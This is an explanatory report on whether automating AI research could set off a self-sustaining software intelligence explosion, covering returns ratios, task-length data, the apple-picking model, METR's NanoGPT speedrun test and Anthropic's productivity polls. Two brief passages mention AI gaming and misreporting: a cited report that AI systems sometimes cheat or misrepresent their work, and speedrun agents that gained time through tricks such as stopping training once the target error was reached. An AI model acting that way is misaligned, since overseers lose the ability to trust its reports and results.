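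Suppose efficiency keeps doubling but AI never learns to do more than 90 per cent of the tasks. Research levels off at about 370 times its original level. Improvements keep getting harder, so progress slows. Progress also slows, though less abruptly, if AI keeps learning new tasks but too slowly.

If AI learns to do nearly every task but efficiency stays fixed, with AI labour at ten times human labour, research can never exceed eleven times its original level. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among AI researchers. Without efficiency gains, a constant population faces harder and harder problems, and its progress slows under the Jones equation.

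### A temporary acceleration can come first

The lower ratio applies eventually, but not at every moment. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's compute could supply the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands, so AI labour would be roughly a thousand times human labour, the level in the table's "1,000 times" column.

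At that level, unlimited AI labour would add only about 2 per cent to research if AI could do half the tasks. Raising AI's capability from 50 to 90 per cent of tasks would increase research about 36-fold. Progress could therefore accelerate for a while even with efficiency returns below one, because AI labour would already be plentiful and capability would be the main constraint. The acceleration would end once AI could do so many tasks that AI labour became scarce again. Tadepalli's definition of a software intelligence explosion excludes such temporary accelerations.

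### From task lengths to capability returns

The efficiency returns equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour. To estimate efficiency growth, Tadepalli gives half the weight to the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. With the effect of cheaper hardware removed, the price data imply a 3.2-fold efficiency gain a year. Three estimates based on training compute share the other half of the weight. The combined estimate is about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year, which gives the efficiency returns of 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) mentioned earlier. Using the price data alone would give returns of 1.36. Counting experimental compute as research effort would lower the 1.07 to 0.80.

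Capability is harder to measure, because no one has published a full list of AI research tasks with a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli infers the share that AI can do from how long tasks take people. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled professionals on software and research tasks, then estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. On METR's figures, the horizon of the leading models has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon, h, and none that is longer.

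The calculation also needs to know how research work divides between short and long tasks. Tadepalli assumes that the long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of working hours spent on tasks longer than h falls by the same proportion each time h doubles:

$$1-\alpha \propto h^{-k}$$

METR's tasks give a k of 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon removes about 60 per cent of the work that people still do. If people did 30 per cent of the research, one doubling would leave them with 12 per cent, and the next with about 5 per cent.

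Part of the growth in horizons came from larger training runs, which a fixed stock of chips would rule out. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of it to software. A doubling time of 131 days is a continuous growth rate of 1.93 a year, and research labour grew at 0.86 a year, which gives:

$$r_C = \frac{1.31 \times 0.46 \times 1.93}{(1-0.61) \times 0.86} \approx 3.45$$

The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. At the central value, each doubling of cumulative research effort cuts the share of tasks left to people by a factor of about 2.5 and raises the human ceiling about elevenfold.

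### Why both ratios hold in only 49 per cent of draws

To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli made 200,000 random draws, each time picking a value for each of the six inputs from its plausible range. Both ratios exceeded one in 49 per cent of the draws. The capability returns alone did so in 37 per cent, the efficiency returns alone in 7 per cent, and neither in the remaining 7 per cent. The efficiency returns were lower than the capability returns in 80 per cent of draws.

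Tadepalli states that the 49 per cent is a share of draws, not the probability of an explosion. It depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs and does not account for the chance that the model itself is wrong. The finding that efficiency is the more likely constraint is more robust, because it depends only on which ratio is lower, not on whether either falls just above or just below one. An error in the growth rate of research labour would not affect this finding, because both ratios have that rate in the denominator.

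Both central estimates exceed one, but the median of the lower ratio is 0.99. The efficiency returns are above one in 56 per cent of draws, including about 7 per cent of all draws in which the capability returns are not. Both ratios therefore exceed one in only 49 per cent of draws, so the median of the lower ratio is below one. This median is lower than either central estimate because either ratio can be the lower one in a given draw. Tadepalli sees no meaningful difference between 0.99 and 1.07 with data this noisy, but checking either ratio alone would make an explosion look more likely than checking both.

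None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency gains met both conditions, while 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest gains did. Knowing the pace of efficiency gains exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24 per cent.

### Task length, judgement and the end of human work

The capability estimate depends on how much research consists of very long tasks, for which there is the least data. Tadepalli fitted the Pareto distribution to only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and the longest measured task took 18.5 hours. The fit implies that tasks longer than 160 hours, about a working month, take up less than 1 per cent of research time. Including tasks as short as one hour in the fit lowers k to 0.52, which would raise that share to roughly 11 per cent and reduce the capability returns to about 1.4. Research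 projects often last months, so the estimate depends partly on whether a project counts as one long task or many short ones.

A task's length is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty. A researcher may choose between two lines of work in a few minutes by drawing on years of experience, whereas labelling thousands of images is slow but easy. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, and they need little outside context, so they leave out much of what makes research hard to delegate. And if AI succeeds at a task only half the time, someone may still have to check the result. Tadepalli replies to the last point that horizons at 80 per cent reliability have grown at the same rate as those at 50 per cent, and that the calculation uses only the growth rate.

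The model distinguishes quality from quantity between tasks but not within a task. If an AI system became better than any person at choosing research directions, Tadepalli would count this as an efficiency gain on that task, equivalent to more copies making adequate choices. The problem with Radford and the students therefore recurs on a smaller scale. Tadepalli considers the equivalence easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole. It is reasonable for routine coding but doubtful for judgement, so the model could fail to predict an acceleration driven by AI with superhuman judgement. Chan and colleagues report that, in some situations, AI systems already predict which research ideas will work more accurately than human experts do.

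The model leaves out experimental compute, so a shortage of it could prevent an explosion even if both ratios were above one. It also leaves out full automation, because the share of work left to people in Tadepalli's equations keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Eth and Davidson, by contrast, begin with AI that can do everything. If AI could do every research task, the limit set by human work would disappear and only the condition on efficiency would remain. That condition holds in 56 per cent of the draws, only seven percentage points more than the share that accelerates while people still do some of the research.

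### Jones and Tonetti on weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use a similar model to argue that AI will change the economy slowly. They set σ at 0.3 and call complementary tasks "weak links" because the scarcest task limits total output. They point out that computers earned about 4.3 per cent of US business income around 2000 but only about 3 per cent more recently, even though computing power had grown enormously. If computers could easily substitute for other inputs, their share should have risen.

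With σ at 0.3, even infinite productivity on some tasks adds little to output. Jones and Tonetti calculate that performing all current software tasks infinitely well would raise output by less than 2 per cent, because software makes up about 2 per cent of the economy. Doing the same for cognitive work that accounts for a third of output would raise output by less than a fifth. Both calculations hold output on all other tasks fixed. Tadepalli's human ceiling rises much faster, partly because people in that model move to the tasks that AI cannot do.

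Jones and Tonetti also let automation speed up the production of ideas, which improve machines and lead to further automation. In a version based on the historical record of US business as a whole, income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than it would have been at today's growth rate. In a second version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

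The model has its own threshold of one for how strongly ideas, machines and output reinforce each other. That strength is 0.95 in the first version and 2.06 in the second. Even at 2.06, the explosion takes about forty years, because people keep doing some essential tasks until near the end of that period. Change can therefore stay gradual for decades even when the ratio is well above one.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) applies the argument to research. Computers invert matrices extremely quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He expects large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Cunningham and colleagues likewise say that a lack of research taste could keep human labour scarce.

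### How fast the human share shrinks

Jones and Tonetti differ from Tadepalli much more over the speed of automation than over σ. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year in US business as a whole, and 4.2 per cent in the computer industry. Tadepalli's central values imply that software progress alone removes about 69 per cent of the remaining human work in AI research each year. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, instead attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to the importance that economists give to weak links.

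Putting Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3 into Tadepalli's formula would lower the capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.9, which is still above the threshold. Keeping σ at 0.61 but using Jones and Tonetti's fastest automation rate would lower the returns to about 0.1. At that rate, the tasks still done by people would prevent self-sustaining acceleration no matter how efficient AI became.

Neither rate comes from direct observation of AI research. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over, a measurement they call "heroic". Their measurement covers decades in which most machines could not write software or read a research paper. Tadepalli's rate describes what recent AI systems can do on test tasks, not what companies have handed over to them. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar distinction, noting that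 companies may continue to employ people because of regulation or slow adoption even when AI can do research as well as people at the same cost.

Chan and colleagues give reasons to expect AI research to automate faster than most other work. It takes place mainly on computers, many of its results are easy to measure, and a company that automates it gains an advantage over its rivals. AI companies also have detailed records of their own work to train on. In 2023, leading systems could complete only tasks lasting seconds, but they now complete research tasks that take experts hours or days. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that they will handle months-long projects by mid-2028. Chan and colleagues therefore think people should take seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that automation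 will come earlier than Jones's forecasts assume, and so predicts economic growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040.

The evidence for rapid automation is strongest for work that companies can specify and score. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete, and that AI systems sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work. They argue that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation is fast enough, but the model they cite for this includes hardware as well as software. They also say no one has data showing which research tasks will remain difficult or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

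## Would the ratio fall from one AI generation to the next?

In the Jones equation, λ and β are constants, so r stays the same no matter how much efficiency rises. But if r falls as AI improves, acceleration can begin and then die out. If r rises, a process that starts below the threshold may cross it later.

### Ceilings and growth spurts

Some components of an AI system, such as kernels, have an obvious maximum efficiency. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two matrices. If a kernel runs at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency, research can at most double its efficiency, and its returns ratio must fall to zero as it approaches that limit. Other algorithms have already improved by orders of magnitude and may do so again.

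Progress on one component can also lose its value because another component stands still. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes whose computing costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are their efficiencies, the efficiency of the whole is given by:

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

Suppose the two processes start out equally efficient, so that each accounts for half the cost, and AI can improve only the second. Doubling A₂ removes a quarter of the total cost, which raises A by a third. Even making the second process infinitely efficient would remove only half the cost, so A can at most double.

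| Improvement in the second process | Improvement in the whole | Effect on the whole of a further 1% gain in the second process |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00-fold | 0.50% |
| 2-fold | 1.33-fold | 0.33% |
| 4-fold | 1.60-fold | 0.20% |
| 8-fold | 1.78-fold | 0.11% |
| 32-fold | 1.94-fold | 0.03% |
| Unlimited | 2.00-fold | 0 |

Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", an acceleration that lasts only while the part that AI improves is still a large enough share of the total cost. Suppose that part starts at 90 per cent of the cost and has a returns ratio of 4 on its own, with no duplicated research (λ = 1). Suppose also that each doubling of overall efficiency doubles research effort. Overall progress then accelerates until the part is 5.4 times as efficient as at the start and the whole is 3.75 times as efficient. After that, progress slows even though the part still has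 a ratio of 4, and the whole can never become more than ten times as efficient as at the start. If the part starts at only half the cost, overall progress never accelerates.

An analyst who measured returns early in such a spurt would get a high ratio and could easily mistake it for a permanent one. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making finished models run faster, and least where it takes many, such as designing new architectures. A stalled spurt could resume if AI learned to improve the part that was holding it back.

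### Why more copies of one model may stop helping

A model may also run out of improvements it can find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot picking apples. The robot is cheap and fast, but it can reach only the lower branches. People are slower but can reach the whole tree.

Let q be the share of apples within the robot's reach, x the money spent on people and y the money spent on robots. If u and v are the rates at which people and robots find the remaining apples, then:

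$$\text{share of apples remaining} = q\,e^{-ux-vy} + (1-q)\,e^{-ux}$$

The first term covers the low apples, which both people and robots can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick. In the next table, robots can reach 30 per cent of the apples and find them ten times as fast per dollar as people. With one unit of spending, people working without robots can pick 63 per cent of the apples.

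| Spending | Picked by robots alone | Picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 26% | 18% |
| 0.35 | 29% | 30% |
| 1 | 30% | 63% |
| 3 | 30% | 95% |

The cheapest plan in this example is to spend the first 0.135 units on robots and everything after that on people. After that switch, each dollar spent on people removes the same percentage of the remaining apples as it would have without the robots. In this model, then, an AI agent brings a one-time jump but doesn't change the later pace of human research.

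Extra copies of a model are therefore a poor substitute for extra people. An agent might match a week of one person's work, but running it twice would produce less than two weeks' work, because the second run searches branches that the first has already searched. When Cunningham and Shetty translate their model into the Jones equation, the elasticity of human effort stays constant while the elasticity of agents' effort declines.

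If the existing copies of an AI researcher have already found nearly everything they can, extra copies add almost nothing, and progress depends on making the next model able to find more. This possibility challenges the simple model, in which twice as many AI researchers always produce more.

Cunningham and Shetty cite several cases in which agents improved on well-studied algorithms but made only shallow changes. In one, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent spend about two days trying to improve the training of a small language model. The agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by around 11 per cent. Karpathy considered the gains real but not groundbreaking. Cunningham and Shetty's own estimates of how much agents could improve a well-optimised algorithm in March 2026 range from the equivalent of a week of professional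 work to a month.

### METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun

METR (2026) measured how much progress AI agents make before their returns level off. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

The study introduces the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. The agent gives better value until spending reaches that level, after which the human does. The agent's costs include running the model and the computing power for its experiments.

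To estimate how much human work the records took, METR interviewed two leading contestants and had a language model judge the effort behind each record. METR's estimate was roughly 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent cut in training time, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. This may be too low, because it leaves out much of the thinking, reading and outside research behind a successful idea.

METR then gave six AI models one run each, with up to $10,000 to spend over five days. All six started from the contest's 78th record, a training time of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. Each model could use 32 graphics processors and test its ideas as often as it liked. Random variation makes some solutions look faster than they are, so METR re-ran at least 40 times every solution that a model reported as an improvement.

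The apparent gains from OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5 per cent, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1 per cent. Speedups of that size match one or two typical human contributions. The contest's maintainer judged that about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth adopting. Some of the rest came from tricks such as stopping training as soon as the error reached the target.

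The better agents kept finding improvements as their spending rose into the thousands of dollars, but each doubling of spending added only roughly the same gain. An agent that spends the full $10,000 on a 1.5 per cent gain pays about $6,700 per percentage point, against $2,500 for people. METR thinks its setup wasted money, since experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. It expects a more efficient setup to reach the same gains for less money, but not to raise the maximum gain much.

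The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If people needed only $1,000 for a 1 per cent improvement, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall from $3,300 to $120. At $10,000 it would rise to $14,400. The finding that matters for the returns ratio is that the agents' curve flattened early, as the apple-picking model predicts, and this doesn't depend on the assumed cost. However, Cunningham and Shetty also worked on the METR study, so the prediction and the test come partly from the same people, and one run per model on one small program is not much data.

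The study also tested agents working alone. People using agents as assistants might progress much faster than either would separately, but METR did not measure that.

### Does each new model restart progress?

Even if each AI model soon runs out of ideas, progress could still accelerate from one generation to the next. Cunningham and Shetty extend their model by letting the robot grow. Each generation of AI picks every apple it can reach, and the harvest determines how tall the next generation will be.

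Whether this sustains itself depends on how densely the apples hang just above the robot's current reach. If each extra centimetre of reach yields enough apples to add 1.2 centimetres to the next robot, the gains in height run 1, 1.2, 1.44 and keep growing. If each centimetre adds only 0.8, the gains run 1, 0.8, 0.64 and shrink towards zero, for a total of five centimetres. Progress from AI alone dies out when the multiplier is below one, just as the chain reaction in Yudkowsky's fission pile dies out when k is below one.

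The density of apples can also change with height. A robot could grow faster and faster through a thick band of apples, then stop when it reaches a sparse one. Cunningham and Shetty suspect that apples are distributed differently on the trees for different parts of AI development. They expect pre-training to have most of its apples near the top, because testing a change at full scale is slow and expensive. Better prompts and agent software are cheap to test, so agents may do well there.

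The mathematician Terence Tao has described a similar pattern in work on open problems posed by Paul Erdős. AI had helped to solve about fifty of them, leaving about six hundred unsolved. Progress had slowed by then, and Tao thought that after the next big advance in the models "a few more will be breached". If each advance led to only a few more solutions, progress would come in bursts without speeding up overall. It might still look smooth from outside, because companies release models often and human discoveries create new openings for agents.

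METR's results show that newer models can find improvements that older ones miss. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found no way to improve a program that later models did improve. But all six models started from the same record, so the study doesn't show how much a newer model would find after an older one had finished. The gains were also far too small to produce a noticeably better successor, since an improvement of 1.5 per cent is only about a fiftieth of a doubling.

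People had already worked on this program thoroughly, and other parts of AI development may have more room for improvement. METR also left out the newest models, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, as the technology news site The Decoder points out. Anthropic claims that Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends and checks its own work more reliably, which could extend its horizon. To find out whether each generation finds more improvements than the last, METR would have to run successive models in order, starting each from its predecessor's best result, and compare the gains.

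### How far software is from its limits

The apple-picking model does not specify how many improvements remain in total, a quantity central to Forethought's simulation of a software intelligence explosion. The simulation starts when AI can replace every human researcher at a company. It holds the stock of chips fixed and sets a limit on how efficient software can become. As in Forethought's estimate of r, the ratio falls in equal steps as software improves and reaches zero at the limit.

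With this rule, the acceleration ends long before the limit. If r starts at r₀, it drops to one after a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the remaining doublings, which is one sixth of them when r₀ is 1.2 and half when r₀ is 2.

The next table applies the rule to the earlier example, in which r is 1.2, λ is one and the first doubling takes a month. It assumes software can double 30 more times, a billionfold improvement.

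| Doublings completed | Months taken if r stays at 1.2 | Months taken if r falls steadily to zero | Value of the falling r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 15.8 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 8.3 | 97 | 0.4 |

The two columns are almost the same for the first five doublings, so an observer at that point could not tell whether r was constant or falling. If r is constant, efficiency goes to infinity soon afterwards, but if r is falling, the twentieth doubling alone takes about three and a half years.

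Forethought ran its simulation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs:

- Full automation makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast at first, with a median of 8.
- The ratio starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with the median of 1.2 given earlier.
- Software can still improve by between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before reaching its limits.

Forethought measured the results in years of AI progress at the recent pace, counting gains from both software and computing power. In about 60 per cent of runs, at least three years of progress happened within one year, and in about 20 per cent, at least ten years did. Within four months, the same amounts of progress happened in about 40 and 10 per cent of runs. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software, so three years of total progress requires six years' worth of software improvements.

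These percentages depend on uncertain inputs, and the weakest is the distance to the limits. Forethought estimates that the first AI able to automate the research could become about 10,000 times more efficient, or four orders of magnitude, before it learned as efficiently as a person does. The rest of the range depends on how far software could surpass human learning, for instance with better data, which Forethought says involves "a fair amount of guesswork". The steady fall in r is also a guess, and Forethought says it could be too aggressive or too conservative. Other researchers would choose very different numbers. Forethought cites Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that such an explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude.

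Forethought replies that readers should not trust the exact figures, and defends only a broad conclusion. Forethought thinks progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been, and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not be thirty times as fast without a major change in how AI works. A thirtyfold speed-up would take about 30 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains, far more than even Forethought's highest estimate. The conclusion also held in two variants of the simulation, one in which companies use some of the software gains to shorten training runs and one in which automation arrives gradually.

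The variants test the structure of the simulation, but they don't make the inputs less uncertain. The lower end of the conclusion is better supported, because a large initial speed-up can produce three years of progress even if r is somewhat below one. Ten years of progress requires both a distant limit and a ratio that stays favourable until software gets close to that limit. If Erdil and Barnett are right about how far away the limit is, neither three nor ten years of progress is likely.

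### The time each generation takes

In the continuous Jones equation, every small gain in efficiency immediately speeds up the search for the next, but a company has to finish a new model before it can use that model for research. Ord calls the time for one pass round this loop the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can head towards infinity in a finite time.

For capability to become infinite within a finite period, the gains must add up without limit, and generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into that period. In Solomonoff's example, each doubling took half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fitted into four years. If generation times halved in the same way, capability would become infinite even if each generation added only the same fixed amount.

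Generation times that shrink more slowly do not have this effect. If the nth generation takes 12/n months, so that the first four take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, the first twelve take about three years in total and the first thousand about seven and a half. The total time grows without limit as generations are added, so only finitely many generations are complete by any given date.

If each generation takes at least some fixed amount of time, capability can't become infinite in a finite time, however large each gain is. For example, if a training run can never take less than three months, a company completes at most four generations a year, or forty in ten years. Even if each generation multiplied capability by a million, the result after ten years would be enormous but finite.

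The next table shows the effect of a fixed delay when r = 2, λ = 1 and β = 0.5. The continuous model reaches infinity after twelve months. In the other two columns, each generation does research at a constant pace until its successor is ready.

| Time | No delay | New generation every 3 months | New generation every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | 2.4 | 1 |
| 9 months | 16 | 4.3 | 1 |
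| 12 months | Infinite | 8.8 | 3 |
| 24 months | – | about 4,100 | 13 |
| 36 months | – | about 8 million billion | 111 |

With a three-month minimum delay, efficiency no longer becomes infinite, and it grows considerably more slowly in the first year. By the third year, it is still growing far faster than any exponential, though the software would almost certainly have reached its limits by then. A year-long delay gives outsiders much more time to react. Any minimum delay prevents the curve from becoming vertical, but the length of the delay matters more for how fast AI would improve.

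Both delayed columns are examples of growth that is faster than exponential and yet never becomes infinite. Ord also finds such growth in continuous models, for example when:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A \log A$$

The proportional growth rate is then log A, which rises with A. Log A doubles at regular intervals, so A might go from 10 to 100 in one interval, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. A eventually outgrows any exponential but stays finite at every date. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number, because they benefited slightly from one another's work.

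In the Jones equation with a constant r, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. In continuous models generally, Ord regards faster-than-exponential growth that stays finite as a narrow class of exceptions. Such growth becomes the normal case once each pass round the loop takes a minimum time. A growth rate that rises from 10 per cent a month to 20 and then 30 is therefore not a sign that the quantity will reach infinity, since it would stay finite if this pattern continued.

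Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An agent can rewrite its own scaffolding in seconds, but he expects this to soon stop yielding improvements if the underlying model stays the same. Better pre-training takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

He describes a plausible path in which automation first shortens the time each generation takes, so growth speeds up. Once that time can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential at a constant rate, much higher than before, if each generation still improves on the last by the same percentage. Finally, AI approaches some ceiling and levels off. On this path, returns accelerate only in the first phase.

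The process could still be fast and dangerous. Ord points out that if research jumped to ten times its former speed and stayed there, each year would bring ten years of progress at the old rate. He also warns that measuring returns over a limited range cannot prove or rule out growth to infinity, because that depends on the whole future course of the process.

### Why the ratio might hold steady or rise

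The NanoGPT contest contains evidence that returns need not fall quickly. METR found that as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, each 1 per cent improvement took people about the same amount of work. Efficiency doubled over that range, so β was close to zero. The contestants said that good ideas became scarcer while their tools and intuition improved, and that the two effects roughly cancelled out.

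METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. A 1 per cent gain cost only about $200 in the contest's early months, less than a tenth of the later figure. But most of those early improvements came from published research, so the $200 leaves out what other people had spent developing the ideas. The comparison shows that using existing ideas costs little, but it provides little evidence about how quickly original ones become harder to find.

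New paradigms are a second reason r might not fall. Each method usually has its own ceiling, and a new method may have a higher one. A new method also needs new kernels, settings and training schedules that nobody has yet optimised, so there are easy improvements to find again. In October 2024, contestants developed Muon, a new way of adjusting a network's parameters during training. It cut the contest's training time by 21 per cent, and developers have since used it in models with as many as a trillion parameters.

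But past estimates of r already include discoveries of this kind, such as the transformer and the Chinchilla rule. Assuming that r stays constant therefore means assuming that important new methods will keep arriving as research effort grows. For r to rise, these methods would have to come more often or bring larger gains than before.

Cunningham and colleagues think the research value of a given improvement in AI is probably growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If so, each doubling of efficiency would supply more research effort than the last, which could offset the growing difficulty of the problems. A system better than any human researcher might also find methods that people would never have thought of.

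METR's agents did not come close to that. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution, mostly by adjusting a few settings, and the contest's maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Human contestants more often changed the architecture in ways that would help other models too. Forethought's simulation leaves out both a burst of new paradigms and the possibility that the current paradigm runs out soon after full automation. Forethought concludes that the simulation underestimates the chances of both very large and very small explosions.

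A new paradigm could also arrive after the ratio had fallen below one. Progress would have slowed by then, but the AI researchers would still be working and would far outnumber any human research force. If they found a method with a much higher ceiling, progress could accelerate again from a more advanced level.

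## Do the AI companies' own figures show a ratio above or below one?

AI companies now publish figures on how much of their research AI systems do, so outsiders can look for the feedback loop where it would first appear. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used such figures in a rough calculation and concluded that the loop was too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it seemed to be strengthening. Seven weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its Claude models about twice as fast as before. Both findings could be right, because progress can speed up for a while even with a ratio below one.

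### A test with three elasticities

The simple model assumes that a doubling of efficiency doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues split this step in two. Better algorithms first make an AI system more capable, and the more capable system then adds to research effort. With the notation used so far, their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is:

$$r \times \varepsilon_{E,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

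- r is the returns ratio, which they call the return to research.
- ε with the subscript E,C is the percentage rise in research effort, E, when AI capability, C, rises by 1 per cent.
- ε with the subscript C,A is the percentage rise in capability when algorithmic efficiency, A, rises by 1 per cent.

Multiplying the last two gives m in the earlier condition, m × r > 1. Here m is a quantity to measure while holding the number of staff and chips fixed.

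Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They define C as e raised to the power of the index, so each extra point multiplies C by about 2.7. The choice of scale doesn't affect the result, because a different scale would raise one of the two elasticities and lower the other by the same factor.

### The calculation

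They set r to 1 because efficiency, staff and experimental compute had each roughly tripled every year. To estimate how capability responds to efficiency, they compare models trained with different amounts of compute and find a slope of about 6.5, so a doubling of training compute goes with a gain of about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling efficiency would bring the same gain, but the scale-dependent methods found by Gundlach and colleagues call this assumption into question.

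The third number, the response of research effort to capability, has almost no direct evidence behind it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore work out how large it would have to be:

$$\varepsilon_{E,C} > \frac{1}{1 \times 6.5} \approx 0.15$$

Each point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

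To see whether the real response comes close, they look at a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not conclusively shown that AI made engineers any faster, and one well-known trial found that it slowed them down. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI had raised their output about fourfold. If research effort also rose fourfold over the 16 points, the rise per point was:

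$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.087$$

That is about 9 per cent, short of the 15 per cent needed. The product of the three elasticities is then 0.56. A doubling of efficiency would produce only a little more than half a doubling of research effort, and the gains would shrink with each round of improvement.

The next table repeats the calculation for other rises in research effort over the same 16 points. The rises per point are continuous rates.

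| Rise in research effort | Rise per index point | Product if r = 1 | r needed for a product of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 2.9% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 2-fold | 4.3% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 4-fold | 8.7% | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 12-fold | 15.5% | 1.01 | 1.0 |

The gap between 9 and 15 per cent is larger than it looks, because the rises compound. Research effort would have had to rise almost twelvefold over 16 points to meet the condition.

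But the answer depends on r as much as on the survey. If r were 1.89, the 2025 estimate for language models, a true fourfold rise would be just enough. In a note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft, and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The product also leaves out the channel the simple model relied on, in which cheaper AI lets the same chips run more AI researchers. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues treat reducing the cost of running AI as a second field of research with its own feedback loop. Its contribution adds to the main loop's, so the total could exceed one even if the main loop's alone did not. They suspect the second loop is weak at present, because the agents in METR's NanoGPT study gained little from extra spending after the first few thousand dollars.

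### Why a fourfold uplift is probably too high

The fourfold figure is the median answer from a March 2026 poll of 130 members of Anthropic's research teams, which Anthropic described that June in *When AI builds itself*. Respondents estimated how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, compared with what they would have produced on similar projects without any AI. Anthropic expects the true uplift was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases, and software developers overestimated their gains from AI in other research.

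Even an accurate answer would overstate the rise in research effort, because research effort also includes computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If a 1 per cent rise in staff output raises research effort by a third of 1 per cent, a fourfold rise in output raises research effort only 1.6-fold. This case is shown in the first row of the table and is far below the threshold.

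The calculation also combines figures from different models. Staff rated Mythos Preview, but the 16-point gap is between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scored higher than Opus 4.8, the rise per point was smaller still.

An average over 16 points can still hide a response that has become much stronger towards the end. Cunningham and colleagues think the response has probably strengthened, because earlier models helped research so little. The newest staff polls also suggest this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimate that they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before.

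Taken at face value, that doubling would meet the 15 per cent threshold if the internal model scored at most 4.5 points above Mythos 5. If staff account for only a third of research effort, the gap would have to be at most 1.5 points. However, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these informal Slack polls very weak evidence, because staff answered with little effort and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

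### Estimating the response from spending

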